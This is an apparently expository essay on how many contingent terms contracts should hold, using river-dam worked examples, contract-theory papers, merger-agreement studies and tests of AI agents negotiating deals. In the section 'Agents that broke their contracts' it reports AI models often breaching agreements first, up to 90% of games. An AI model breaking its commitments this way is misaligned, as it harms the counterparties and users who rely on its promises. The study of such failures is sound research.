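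Conditional terms can adjust the release to the weather, since a sensible release in a wet season could empty the reservoir in a dry one. They can also split the risk of a shortage between the towns, whereas a fixed release leaves the upstream town to bear any shortage alone. If the harm to a town rises with the square of its shortage, a shortage of four units does 16 units of harm when one town bears it all, but eight in total when each town goes short by two.

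Finally, contingent terms can protect an investment that one side makes before the other side performs. Suppose the downstream town is considering a $3 million treatment plant that is useful only if water arrives in dry seasons. If the agreement doesn't cover dry seasons, the upstream town can wait until the plant is finished and then demand a very high price for the water, which economists call hold-up. A downstream town that expects this may never build the plant. A promise of dry-season water at a set price removes the threat.

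Limiting conditions does not always sacrifice this protection. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) showed that fixed-price contracts without conditions can often give people the right incentive to invest. Hold-up leaves the investor with too little of the benefit in some situations, and the rules on breach give the investor too much in others, but a well-chosen contract can balance the two effects. The loss is easier to see and calculate when the conditions are meant to adapt the agreement to the weather.

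### How much a few rainfall bands recover

Suppose rainfall, r, is equally likely to take any value from 0 (extremely dry) to 1 (extremely wet), and the ideal release equals the rainfall. If the dam releases x, the towns together lose (x − r)². They lose 0.01 if the release misses the ideal by 0.1 and 0.25 if it misses by 0.5, so large errors account for most of the loss.

Without conditions, the agreement can name only one release. The best choice is the middle, 0.5, and the expected loss is the average squared distance from the middle:

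∫₀¹ (½ − r)² dr = 1/12

Now divide rainfall into k bands of equal width and set a release for each band, again at its middle. Each band is a smaller copy of the original problem, with a width of 1/k instead of 1. Every error shrinks by a factor of k, so every squared error shrinks by k²:

Remaining expected loss = 1/(12k²)

Share of the possible gain recovered = 1 − 1/k²

Suppose a squared error of 1 would cost the towns $12 million. The best fixed release would then cost them $1 million on average.

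| Rainfall bands | Expected loss | Share of the possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed release) | $1,000,000 | 0% |
| 2 | $250,000 | 75% |
| 3 | $111,111 | 89% |
| 4 | $62,500 | 94% |
| 8 | $15,625 | 98% |
| 16 | $3,906 | More than 99% |

Two bands need only one condition: release 0.25 if rainfall is below 0.5, and 0.75 otherwise. That condition saves $750,000, while going from 8 bands to 16 saves less than $12,000.

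The formula "release as much as the rainfall" does even better, recovering the whole gain without any bands, so these towns would lose nothing under a limit on conditions. But it works only because the ideal release rises in a straight line with rainfall. If the downstream hospital needs at least 0.2 in any weather, the formula needs an exception.

The bakery's two hundred $5 clauses, by contrast, each cover a separate mishap, so a limit of four would preserve at most $20 of the possible $1,000, or 2%. Extra conditions add rapidly less value when they refine the response to a single quantity such as rainfall, but not when each covers a new event that matters as much as the last. A limit of four could therefore be nearly harmless in one agreement and remove almost all the contingent value from another.

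### Three conditions, 64 cases

The ideal release probably depends on more than rainfall. It may also depend on how full the reservoir is at the start of the season and how hot the summer is downstream. Dividing each of these three conditions into four bands gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the agreement may need a different release for each.

Suppose the three conditions are independent and equally important, and each raises or lowers the ideal release by its own amount. The share of the gain recovered is then the average of the shares for the three conditions:

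| How the towns divide the conditions | Cases | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Four bands for rainfall, nothing for the others | 4 | 31% |
| Two bands each for rainfall and reservoir level | 4 | 50% |
| Two bands for all three | 8 | 75% |
| Four bands for all three | 64 | 94% |

When only rainfall mattered, four cases were enough to recover 94% of the gain. Now that other conditions matter too, towns that divide each condition into bands this way need 64 cases to recover the same share, and they lose at least half the gain if they are limited to four.

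A good drafter can shorten the text. In this example the three effects are added together, so three tables of four lines each produce all 64 releases in 12 lines. But the reader still has to combine three facts to work out what the dam will release. The shortcut also fails if the conditions interact, for example if heat matters only when the reservoir is low. The towns would then have to write out many more of the 64 cases or accept a cruder rule.

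### Why people leave conditions out

Economists have long tried to explain why real contracts leave out many conditions that would have some value. *Costly Contract Contingencies* (Dye, 1985) models contracts in which contingencies are costly to include. If each rainfall band costs $10,000 to draft, for example, the towns should stop at six bands, where drafting and the remaining loss total about $88,000. If AI agents cut the cost of a band to $10, the best number rises to about 58. The number of bands rises only about tenfold when drafting becomes a thousand times cheaper, because each new band is worth less than the one before.

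Perhaps the obstacle is that nobody can write down a complete contract. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, treated a contract as an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for determining the outcome from what has happened. "Release as much as the rainfall" is a short algorithm, but a rule that assigned an arbitrary release to every possible rainfall reading might have no finite text. Anderlini and Felli found that requiring contracts to be algorithms makes them incomplete only if a similar restriction also applies to how the parties select their contract. AI agents select contracts by running algorithms too, so they would presumably face both restrictions, however fast they draft.

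In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) doubted that it matters much if parties can't describe every contingency. Two towns may be unable to list everything that could block a canal but still know the chance that a blockage will cost them $1 million or $5 million. Maskin argued that risk-averse parties who can foresee the probabilities of their payoffs can do as well as if they could describe every event. Such a deal may be hard to enforce, though, because a court usually wants evidence of what the other side did, not just of a loss.

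#### Rigid terms and open terms

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) distinguishes two ways in which a contract can be incomplete. A rigid contract doesn't adjust enough to circumstances, as when the dam must release 0.5 in every season. A contract with discretion doesn't specify behaviour in enough detail, as when the upstream town may release whatever it thinks reasonable. A limit on conditions can push the parties towards either. The upstream town would probably prefer discretion because it controls the dam, but under a rigid contract the downstream town at least knows how much water it will get. An approver can also see what is lost to rigidity by reading the contract, whereas discretion leaves behaviour for somebody to decide later.

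*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) shows that the number of cases depends on the language of the contract. In the paper's airport example, a guard must check a passenger's passport if and only if the passenger has a moustache, and search the bag if and only if it is red. These two clauses cover all four combinations. Ten such pairs of event and action need ten clauses, while a table listing every combination would need 1,024 rows. This works because each event governs a different action. In the river agreement, rainfall, reservoir level and heat all govern the same release, so separate clauses may not be enough.

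Battigalli and Maggi also consider spot contracting, in which parties sign a simple contract and amend it whenever circumstances change. Suppose the two town councils need 30 minutes to agree on a definition of drought and ten minutes to approve a release rule. A contingent term requires both steps once, for a total of 40 minutes. Without it, they spend ten minutes at the start and another ten each time the weather changes. Ignoring any discount for delay, the contingent term saves time if they expect more than three changes. The model therefore predicts more contingent terms where circumstances are less stable and relationships last longer. It can also explain why contracts sometimes gain conditions over time, as researchers found in the American natural gas industry.

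Amendments could replace some of the terms that a cap removes, though the approver would have to decide more often. But in the model, both parties are indifferent to risk and sign each contract after seeing the circumstances. This leaves out the downstream town's reasons for wanting a promise in advance, which were to share the risk of drought and to protect its treatment plant. If the town negotiates only after a drought has begun, it has lost both protections.

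Some conditional terms may even do harm. *More is Less* argues that a term for one situation becomes a reference point in negotiations about others. If the river agreement sets a price of $2 million for extra water in a severe drought, the upstream town may demand a similar price in a mild one. Without the term, the towns might have agreed on a reasonable price more easily. The argument depends on the parties sharing a view of what is reasonable, and two towns competing for water may not.

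### Why small drafting costs matter

In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) ask when a contract should have a finite number of cases even though the parties could afford a perfectly precise one. The answer depends on when the parties pay for precision.

In their model, a principal offers a contract to an agent, which in this literature means anyone hired to do something, not necessarily an AI system. The agent chooses an action on a continuous scale, such as a level of effort, and has private information, such as how hard they find the work. A court treats the agent as innocent until the principal proves a breach, so a promise of effort 0.7 is worthless if the evidence cannot distinguish it from 0.6.

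Every distinction a contract draws between two actions has a cost. Front-end costs arise before signing and apply to every pair of actions the contract distinguishes, including actions nobody ever takes. Back-end costs arise after the agent acts and depend on what the agent did. They include the costs of collecting evidence and proving facts to a court.

The river example shows why front-end costs favour a finite number of cases. A rainfall band of width t occurs with probability t and has an average squared error of t²/12, so it adds t³/12 to the expected loss. Splitting the band in half reduces that loss to t³/48, a gain of t³/16.

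The split also means that the agreement must distinguish every point in the lower half from every point in the upper half. Each half has width t/2, so if κ is the cost per unit of distinction, the added cost is κ × (t/2) × (t/2) = κt²/4. With κ at 0.05 and the same conversion to dollars as before, the figures are:

| Width of the band | Gain from splitting it | Cost of splitting it | Worth splitting? |
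|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| 1/2 | $93,750 | $37,500 | Yes |
| 1/4 | $11,719 | $9,375 | Yes |
| 1/8 | $1,465 | $2,344 | No |

Each time the width halves, the gain falls to an eighth but the cost falls only to a quarter. The cost therefore exceeds the gain once the band is narrow enough, however small κ is. In this example, a split is worthwhile only if the band is wider than 4κ. The river version simplifies the model, which distinguishes an agent's actions rather than amounts of rain, but the general proof by Corrao and colleagues is the source for the gain shrinking with the cube of the width and the cost with the square.

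The proof answers an objection that the economist Jean Tirole raised in 1999. Dye's approach gives every case a fixed price, so a contract with infinitely many cases is infinitely expensive, which is implausible because a simple formula can cover them all. In the new model, perfect precision has a finite price and would cost $300,000 for the river. Seven equal bands would still cost slightly less, about $278,000 including the remaining loss.

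#### Costs that come later

Back-end costs give the principal no reason to merge cases. Suppose the downstream town has to prove in court how much water the dam released. The engineers it hires to establish this will charge much the same whether the agreement has four bands or four hundred. In the model, the back-end cost depends on the action the agent takes, not on how many other actions the contract distinguishes, so it works like an extra cost of production and can change which action the principal wants. The best contract generally has infinitely many cases if there are only back-end costs, but a finite number if there are both kinds of cost.

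Corrao and colleagues work out the number for a buyer who hires a contractor. The best contract offers a set of effort levels, each with its own payment, and the number of levels is within one of:

1 + β²/(12ακ)

Here κ is the front-end cost of a distinction, β measures how quickly extra effort becomes harder, and α measures how much contractors differ in productivity. If α and β are both 1 and κ is 1/32, the buyer should offer four levels. Back-end costs lower the payments but do not appear in the formula.

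Contracts with a few levels are common. The paper cites Europcar's British car rental terms, which set four charges for a dent in the front bumper of a small car: nothing below 2 cm, £542 from 2 to 5 cm, £694 from 5 to 15 cm, and £738 above that. Four bands are easy to write and check, even though dents can be any size.

A finite number can still be large, however. The best number of river bands is about 1/(3κ), so if AI cut the cost of making distinctions by a factor of a thousand, the best number would rise from seven to nearly 6,700. With Dye's kind of cost, the same reduction produced only a tenfold increase. How fast agreements grow depends on whether the cost rises with the number of clauses or with the number of pairs to distinguish. Researchers would have to measure this in real drafting.

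The model could also explain why billion-dollar contracts still use vague phrases such as "best efforts". The formula doesn't include the value to the buyer of each unit of effort, so a more valuable project doesn't necessarily justify more levels. But stakes can also be high because mistakes do more damage. If the damage from releasing the wrong amount of water doubled while drafting costs stayed the same, the towns should use about twice as many bands.

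### Is the approver's reading time a front-end cost?

Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, applies the model to AI and expects cheap drafting to make contracts more complete. Several things could prevent this, including limits on computing, the difficulty of producing evidence that a court will accept, and American laws that restrict legal drafting to licensed lawyers.

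The approver's time may be another obstacle. This is an inference, since none of these models includes a person who must approve a text that software negotiated. But reading has the main features of a front-end cost, because the approver does it before signing and has to consider every clause, including clauses for events that never happen. Tirole (2007), in *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts*, similarly counts the effort of working out a term's implications as a cost of contracting, and argues that contracts can be too complete.

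If reading is a front-end cost, there is a limit to how detailed the best agreement can be, even when drafting is free. Suppose drafting costs the towns nothing, but each approver needs ten minutes to understand one rainfall band. If the approvers are nine councillors whose time is worth $100 an hour, each band costs $150 and the best agreement has 24 bands. If 20,000 voters must approve it in a referendum and their time is worth $20 an hour, each band costs about $67,000 and the best number falls to three, although the river and the drafting technology are the same.

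The calculation assumes that whoever writes the agreement takes the readers' time into account. In the model of Corrao and colleagues, the party that decides how precise to be also pays for the precision. An AI agent that drafts at almost no cost has no incentive to limit precision unless its instructions include the approver's time, so it may write 58 bands for a referendum that justifies three. A cap could prevent this, which seems a better argument for one than the general claim that simple contracts are good. It also suggests that the limit should depend on how many people must read the text.

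Treating reading this way has two problems. First, approvers often sign without reading, which saves time but risks accepting a bad term. Second, others read only the relevant clause, and only when a dispute arises. Their reading is closer to a back-end cost, which in the model gives no reason to limit the number of cases. An approver who is content to look up the right band after the rain has fallen can accept an agreement with four hundred bands. A limit makes more sense if the approver is supposed to judge the deal before accepting it.

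The parties can also postpone some of the thinking. In *Satisficing Contracts*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud model people who need time to deliberate, and find that such people may leave some future transactions open and specify who will decide them. The towns could agree on releases for ordinary seasons and let a joint committee decide them in a drought. That agreement is quick to read, but the approver has to judge the committee instead of a drought rule.

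### When simple terms lose most of the value

In the river example, a single condition recovered three-quarters of the possible gain. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) shows that a simple contract can do much worse when one side cannot see what the other is doing.

Linear contracts pay a fixed share of the result, like a salesperson's commission. Suppose a downstream town pays an upstream town to clear the canal between them, but can observe only how much water arrives. If the upstream town does nothing, water worth $1 million arrives. If it spends $1.33 million on clearing, the water is worth $3 million.

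With a linear contract, the upstream town will clear the canal only if its share of the extra $2 million covers the $1.33 million cost, so it needs a two-thirds share. But it receives two-thirds of the entire $3 million, which leaves the downstream town with $1 million. That is no better than paying nothing and leaving the canal blocked. A conditional term does better: pay $1.33 million if $3 million worth of water arrives, and nothing otherwise. The downstream town then keeps $1.67 million. (The numbers come from an example in the paper, which has no river in it.)

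The gap can widen when the upstream town has more options. With three levels of clearing, the construction that Dütting and colleagues use gives the following figures, in millions of dollars:

| Clearing | Value of the water | Cost of clearing | Share the upstream town needs | Downstream keeps, linear contract | Downstream keeps, conditional payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
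| Partial | 10 | 8.1 | 90% | 1 | 1.9 |
| Full | 100 | 97.2 | 99% | 1 | 2.8 |

Going from partial to full clearing costs the upstream town $89.1 million and adds $90 million in value, so the town will do it only if it receives at least 99% of the extra water's value. A linear contract pays the same share of all the water's value, so to get full clearing it must pay 99% of the total. Under a linear contract, the downstream town keeps $1 million whichever level of clearing it encourages, compared with $2.8 million under a payment that depends on full clearing.

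With more extreme numbers, the ratio in this example approaches three. In general, when the other side has n possible actions, the best contract can earn almost n times as much as the best linear one, but never more than n times. Even with only three possible results, the ratio can grow without limit as the number of actions rises.

However, the three-result example relies on a rather strange contract. The best action has a tiny chance of producing a result that no other action can produce, and the contract pays only for that result. If the chance is one in a thousand, a town that spends $97.2 million on clearing needs a promised prize of $97.2 billion. The mathematics allows such a prize because it assumes that the paying side can afford any sum and that the other side doesn't mind the risk.

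Losses this large occur only when there are many possible actions, a huge range of results and a huge range of costs. Dütting and colleagues think few of the usual applications have all three. For instance, if the best action is worth less than twice as much as the worst, a linear contract earns at least half as much as the best contract. *Bayesian Agency* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) extends the analysis to a principal who doesn't know what kind of agent they are dealing with. The worst-case ratio then grows with the number of possible kinds, but the bad cases involve extremely small rewards. Linear contracts can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result, minus a further loss that shrinks exponentially as that fraction is set lower.

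An approver might also reject the best contract if they saw it. In another example from Dütting and colleagues, the project can produce six results worth between 1 and 5.2. The best contract pays about 3.93 when the result is 5, about 2.04 when it is 5.1, and nothing when it is 5.2. The agent would have reason to hide some of the output, and the approver would struggle to see why the contract made sense.

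In both canal examples, though, the better contract has only one condition and one payment. A rule that allowed only fixed sums and percentages would forbid it, while a cap of one condition would allow it, so the downstream town would lose nothing. The town does need a good estimate of what the clearing costs, because a payment even slightly below that figure achieves nothing. When the estimate is poor, a percentage can be safer.

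## How much are intricate terms worth in real deals and in tests of AI agents?

The river example had an exact answer because it specified what each condition was worth, which real agreements don't do. Merger agreements are probably the best place to look for those values, since both companies have expensive lawyers who negotiate the text closely, and many of the texts are public. For AI agents, researchers have built games simple enough that they can calculate the best possible contract and compare it with the one the agents sign.

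### Merger agreements have more than doubled in length

Coates (2016), in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, studied 564 agreements in which an American buyer paid over $100 million in cash for a publicly traded American company. Their average length rose from 16,994 words in 1994 to 44,730 in 2014. At 200 words a minute, the reading time rose from under an hour and a half to nearly four hours. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade level rose from 20 to 30. Adding about 26 words to the average sentence would produce the same increase if word length stayed the same.

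Coates considers three explanations. Lawyers may add words that change nothing, which Coates calls grandstanding, because clients can't easily judge a contract's quality but can see how much effort went into it. Lawyers may also be reacting to outside events, such as a new statute, or inventing terms that help the parties get what they want. The evidence suggests a mixture of reaction and invention, possibly with some grandstanding.

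The reverse termination fee is a contingent term that is hard to dismiss as padding. The buyer pays it only if the deal collapses for specified reasons, such as a failure of the buyer's financing. The fee became more common as fewer deals allowed the buyer to withdraw if it could not raise the money. Coates cites a study by Cain, Macias and Solomon of 227 private equity buyouts, in which these fees appeared in 50% of deals in 2004, 35% in 2005 and over 80% from 2006 to 2010.

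Coates estimates that new substance accounts for about 20% of the growth, or roughly 5,500 of the 27,700 added words. This is a lower bound because it covers only the reactions and inventions he analysed. The other 22,000 words may contain more new terms, fuller versions of old ones, or padding. The study is good evidence that the growth was not all padding, but it doesn't measure how much value would be lost if a legislature set a strict page limit.

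A term can also be new and substantive without being worth including. The most direct evidence of a benefit concerns the top-up option. It lets a buyer that has already bought most of a company's shares from its shareholders buy new shares from the company itself, and so pass the threshold for completing the merger without a shareholder vote. Coates links top-up options to deals that closed 18 days sooner, about 30% faster, and to a 6% improvement in completion rates. However, these options spread together with other new terms that he did not examine, and companies that want one may be keener to close quickly anyway. If the option caused these improvements, a single conditional term in a contract of tens of thousands of words did a lot of good.

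Short agreements had faults too. Coates finds it more puzzling that earlier agreements did not specify which court would hear a dispute than that later ones do. He suggests that lawyers may have been doing too little before.

Anderson and Manns reached a much less flattering conclusion about the profession. They compared each of 12,000 merger agreements with the closest earlier agreement they could find, and concluded that lawyers rewrite more than half of the text on average, even when the substance is similar. Coates objects that their method seems to count a changed comma as an edit just like a new clause, and that a compression step makes texts look less alike than they are. Fewer than 4% of agreements were less than 10% similar to their precedent when compared in full, but 83% were when the texts were compressed. Coates negotiated more than 50 mergers before becoming a professor, so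 he may be inclined to defend the profession, but a gap that large is a serious problem for the method.

Rewording agreements without changing their substance would still make more work for approvers, because a board that has studied one merger agreement could review the next one faster if the familiar clauses kept the same wording.

### Reacting to risks or following fashion?

Sawyer, who co-leads the mergers practice at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the same growth in *Merger Agreements Are Too Long*. Sawyer recalls that the average public-company agreement had about 50 pages in 2000 and says that it has since more than doubled. Deal teams now collect published agreements from the other side, its competitors and its lawyers, then use software, increasingly with AI, to assemble a draft from the pieces. This makes it easy to add clauses, and hardly anybody removes them.

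The main example is the "material adverse effect" clause, which typically lets a buyer withdraw if the target's business deteriorates badly before the deal closes. Carve-outs list events that don't count, such as a general recession. A 2009 American Bar Association study analysed five customary carve-outs. By the 2024 study, the list had more than tripled, and many definitions now fill over a page and a half. Sawyer sees little evidence that parties rely on these carve-outs. Drafters also add terms in response to outside events. Almost every agreement since COVID-19 mentions pandemics, and almost all have defined "fraud" since an influential 2014 article.

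Coates and Sawyer disagree mainly about how to judge what happened. A pandemic clause is a rational reaction to a new risk in Coates's terms and an example of "recency bias" in Sawyer's. The lack of evidence that parties use a carve-out does not settle whether it is valuable, because it may stop a buyer from even trying to withdraw, and no court record would show that. A carve-out can also be worth having even if it is almost never used, like the bakery's clauses about unlikely mishaps.

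Sawyer's better argument is that negotiators who spend time on the latest fashionable issue have less time for the biggest risks of the particular deal. Approvers face the same trade-off. A board with four hours to read may do better with ten pages on those risks than with eighty pages on everything.

Sawyer also notes that companies now tell shareholders much more about how a merger came about, yet the median settlement of merger lawsuits in Delaware's Court of Chancery rose from $12.2 million in 2014 to $16.5 million in 2024. Inflation accounts for nearly all of that increase, since American consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade. Settlements might have grown more without the extra detail, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the detail helped.

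Sawyer's essay is an experienced lawyer's opinion, and Coates's study mostly shows correlations between terms and outcomes. To measure the value of the extra text, researchers would need agreements that were shorter for reasons unrelated to the deal.

### The supplier game

Researchers have more control when the negotiators are AI agents. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built ContractSim, in which two agents negotiate a supply contract and then perform it. In the main setting, a customer wants pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in six weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the other five. The agents have up to 50 rounds to agree, and they can't renegotiate afterwards.

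The game has six versions, which differ in the level of uncertainty, the caterer's starting capital and the customer's values. In the two most uncertain versions, ingredient prices change at random. An order of six units may bring anything from three to six, although the caterer pays for all six, and up to two leftover units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries.

A contract that promises exact quantities is expensive under these conditions. One pizza, one pasta and one soup together need two units each of mozzarella, basil and tomato. To be sure of having them in the first delivery week, the caterer must order four of each, at an average total cost of $24. In the harder of the two versions, the customer values the three dishes at only $21. The caterer can use some of the leftovers later, but the contract still leaves little profit to share.

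Contingent terms can help by allowing for bad luck. ContractSim recognises three optional kinds:

- rollover, which adds a missed dish to the next delivery;
- substitution, which lets the caterer replace a missing pizza with two pastas or four soups, above a minimum of each dish;
- payment deduction, which lets the customer subtract the price of missing dishes from the next payment.

Sajja and colleagues calculated the best achievable contracts with and without these terms. "Best" means that neither side could gain unless the other lost, and that a competent caterer would have at least a 95% chance of keeping the contract. Contingent terms make no difference when nothing is uncertain, but in the hardest version they allow both sides to do better at the same level of reliability. The paper shows this gap only as two curves on a chart. The curves for the uncertain versions come from sampling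 possible contracts, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of its exact size.

### The agents wrote no contingent terms

The negotiators were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played each role against every model, including itself, three times in each of the six versions. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. None of the contracts contained any of the three optional terms.

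With little or no uncertainty, many of the contracts were close to the best achievable. But in the hardest version, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that left both sides better off than no deal, compared with seven in the other highly uncertain version. Across all versions, about 15% of the agreements made at least one side worse off.

This counts against the idea that simple text protects the approver. These contracts consisted of prices, quantities and payment dates, with no optional conditions, so they would pass almost any complexity cap. Yet a caterer could read every word and still approve a deal that would lose money, because the risk came from the ingredient market, which the text did not mention. A forecast of profit in good and bad weeks would probably have helped more than a simpler contract.

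The instructions may partly explain why the agents left out contingent terms. Both agents had to negotiate prices, a delivery schedule and a payment schedule, and to state the exact quantity of each delivery and amount of each payment. The instructions didn't mention contingencies, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that the task called for fixed numbers. The customer also couldn't see ingredient prices, so a clause that tied payments to them would have been hard to check. The agents' behavior under these instructions doesn't show that they are unable to think of contingent terms.

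Sajja and colleagues then added a warning about the risk of default and a suggestion to consider contingency clauses. The agents included such clauses, but the clauses did little to improve the chance of fulfilment or a measure the paper calls completeness.

Completeness here measures how much of the delivery period the parties can expect to get through before the contract breaks down. If a contract has a 2% chance of failing in each of the five delivery weeks, its chance of surviving all five is about 90%, and its completeness is about 94%. The agents' original contracts averaged nearly the same, with 90.0% survival and 93.8% completeness. A contract can score well without covering any unusual situation if the parties promise so little that it rarely breaks down.

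The chance of fulfilment may also understate the benefit. The calculation assumes that the caterer orders in the most profitable way that still gives a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract, if any way does. When a rollover clause makes a contract easier to fulfil, this caterer can save money by ordering fewer spare ingredients. The clause would then raise profit but barely change the chance of fulfilment. The weak result for prompted clauses therefore does not prove that they were worthless, but it does suggest that telling an agent to add conditions is not enough to make its contracts reliable.

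### Conditions that interact

Badly chosen conditions can ruin a deal. In another part of the study, Sajja and colleagues wrote contracts that benefited both sides, then added different combinations of the three optional terms without changing prices or quantities. Adding payment deduction alone made 9 of 30 contracts worse than no deal for at least one side. A negotiator who adds a condition usually has to adjust the price as well, and an approver who checks each clause separately could miss the need for that adjustment.

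One of the test contracts contains all three optional terms. It requires two $10 pizzas in each delivery and a payment of $68 in week 3. Suppose the caterer delivers everything in week 2 except one pizza. Under the deduction clause, the customer may pay only $58 and never has to make up the difference. Under the rollover clause, the caterer must still deliver the missing pizza in week 4, so the customer gets a free pizza if both clauses are read literally.

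That may be a sensible penalty for late delivery, but neither clause describes it as one. The contract is short and uses ordinary words, so a readability score would not reveal the problem. Limiting the contract to one optional condition would prevent the interaction, but the parties would lose whatever the other condition was worth. A worked example of a late pizza would reveal the interaction and let them keep both conditions.

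### Agents that broke their contracts

Even a well-designed term is worth little if the other side ignores it. In the performance tests, the models carried out 180 prepared contracts, many of them against a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. In the paper's revised results, the models often broke the contract before their partner had done so:

| Model | As customer | As caterer |
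|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% of games | 42% of games |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

Neither contracts that were easier to keep nor extra contingent terms solved this problem. Telling the models not to be the first to break the contract reduced violations substantially, so their behaviour depended heavily on what their users asked for. Their original instructions were to maximise profit or private benefit, and the game had no courts or future business to lose. A real customer's agent would have more reason to pay. Still, an approver who has checked the terms may also need to know how the agent will carry them out.

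### Code, conversation and ordinary language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of a contract matters. In its game, CT-Bench, two AI players cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the same colour as the square, but one player has no blue chips and the other has no red ones. Players score points for reaching the goal and for the chips they have left. On 20 of the 80 boards, neither can reach the goal without two chips' worth of help from the other.

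During play, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's later steps, and can then break the promise. In some games, the players could also negotiate a binding contract before their first move. These were the results on the 20 boards where each needed the other:

| Contract | How it worked | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled to code | A judge model turned the negotiation into a list of squares and who would pay for each. Both players had to accept the list, and a program then made the payments. | 79% |
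| None | The players relied on promises made during play. | 61% |
| Natural language | The players kept the transcript of their negotiation. The judge model reread it at each turn to decide whether it covered the move. | 46% |

Players with a natural-language contract did worse than players with no contract, but this may not be evidence against plain-language mandates. Natural-language and code contracts covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player. Each player needed help with two, so players still had to make further deals during the game. Those with code contracts proposed an average of 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while those with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7.

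Wyse and colleagues think the natural-language contracts made the players rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. When players refused a further deal, they cited their contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was written in natural language and 74% if it was written in code. Similarly, the homeowners became more confident after reading an insurance policy they had misunderstood. The judge model was highly accurate, according to the paper, so misread contracts are probably not the main explanation.

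More importantly for a plain-language mandate, the "natural-language contract" was a conversation, with offers, arguments and changes of mind, and nobody wrote down the final terms. Players with a code contract received a short list of terms and had to approve it. The two conditions therefore differed in language, in whether there was a clean final text, and in whether players had to formally accept it. A fairer test would give players the same list in ordinary sentences, such as "Red pays when Blue steps on the second square of the third row". If that version did as well as the code, the advantage would come from writing the terms down clearly, which is the purpose of a plain-language mandate.

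The code contracts also don't show that intricate terms beat simple ones, because each line named only a square, a payer, a recipient and a colour, with no exceptions or cross-references. The contracts were probably easier to understand than the transcripts, even for a person who had never seen code.

The models are another reason for caution. Wyse and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models, all from 2025, and each played only against a copy of itself. Most played each board once with each kind of contract. A stronger model might detect that its contract covers one square when it needs two, which could shrink or eliminate the gap between code and conversation.

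The contracts also affected who gained. On boards where only one player needed help, code contracts that set payments for squares raised that player's average score by 68%, with no significant change for the stronger player. When players instead negotiated over shares of their final points, only one side received anything from the other on 39% of these boards. An approver may therefore need to check the amounts more carefully in a contract for "a share of the points" than in one that lists squares.

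### Would a cap bind on today's agents?

A limit on the number of contingent terms would not have changed any of the 159 unprompted ContractSim agreements. This suggests that such a cap would do very little harm today when agents negotiate without specific instructions. It would start to restrict agreements once users asked for contingency clauses, which they can do with one sentence in the prompt. Even then, the measured loss in reliability would probably be small if the agents chose their clauses as these three agents did.

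Better negotiators would lose more under a complexity cap, because the best achievable contracts in the hardest version of the game use contingent terms. An agent able to find those contracts would run into the cap. Experienced merger lawyers already would, since they routinely use carve-outs and reverse termination fees. The three ContractSim models are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may already write conditions worth protecting.

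A limit on length, by contrast, could restrict drafts immediately. Sawyer's lawyers use AI to assemble long drafts from other people's agreements, which takes no skill at designing a good condition. An agent that copies fifty standard clauses into the bakery's flour contract would exceed a page limit even if it never produced a useful term for when wheat is expensive.

Tests on current agents are therefore likely to understate how much people will lose in the long run by limiting conditions. The bakery's owner loses nothing from a limit of four if the agent writes no contingent terms. But if its replacement can find ten that are each worth more than the time it takes to read them, the owner has to give up six.

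## When do simple agreements work better than intricate ones?

Intricate terms can fail for reasons other than being hard to read, so even an approver who could understand two hundred clauses in a second might be better off with four.

### Paying for results when nobody can list the shortcuts

In the earlier canal example, a conditional payment beat a percentage share because the downstream town knew everything the upstream town could do and what it would cost. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops that assumption. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely they are, so it judges each contract by the worst average result it could produce.

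Suppose clearing the canal costs the upstream town $25,000. Clearing it brings water worth $150,000 in half of all seasons and $50,000 in the other half, or $100,000 on average. As before, the downstream town sees only how much water arrives. It could offer either a bonus of $52,000 whenever $150,000 worth of water arrives, or half the value of whatever arrives.

The bonus is better for the downstream town if clearing is the upstream town's only option. It pays the upstream town $26,000 on average, just enough to make clearing worthwhile, and leaves the downstream town with $74,000. Suppose the upstream town can also open an old sluice gate for free, which delivers $150,000 worth of water one season in ten and nothing otherwise. Under the bonus, the upstream town's average profit is $5,200 a season from the sluice and $1,000 from clearing, so it stops clearing. Under the half share, it makes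 $25,000 from clearing and only $7,500 from the sluice, so it keeps clearing.

| Contract | Downstream keeps if clearing is the only option | Downstream keeps if the sluice exists | Guaranteed average, whatever else upstream can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 bonus | $74,000 | $9,800 | About $1,900 |
| Half share | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |

The half share guarantees the downstream town $25,000 on average, and the town can work this out without knowing anything about sluices. The upstream town can earn $25,000 by clearing, so it will switch only to something that pays at least as much. The downstream town always keeps as much as the upstream town receives.

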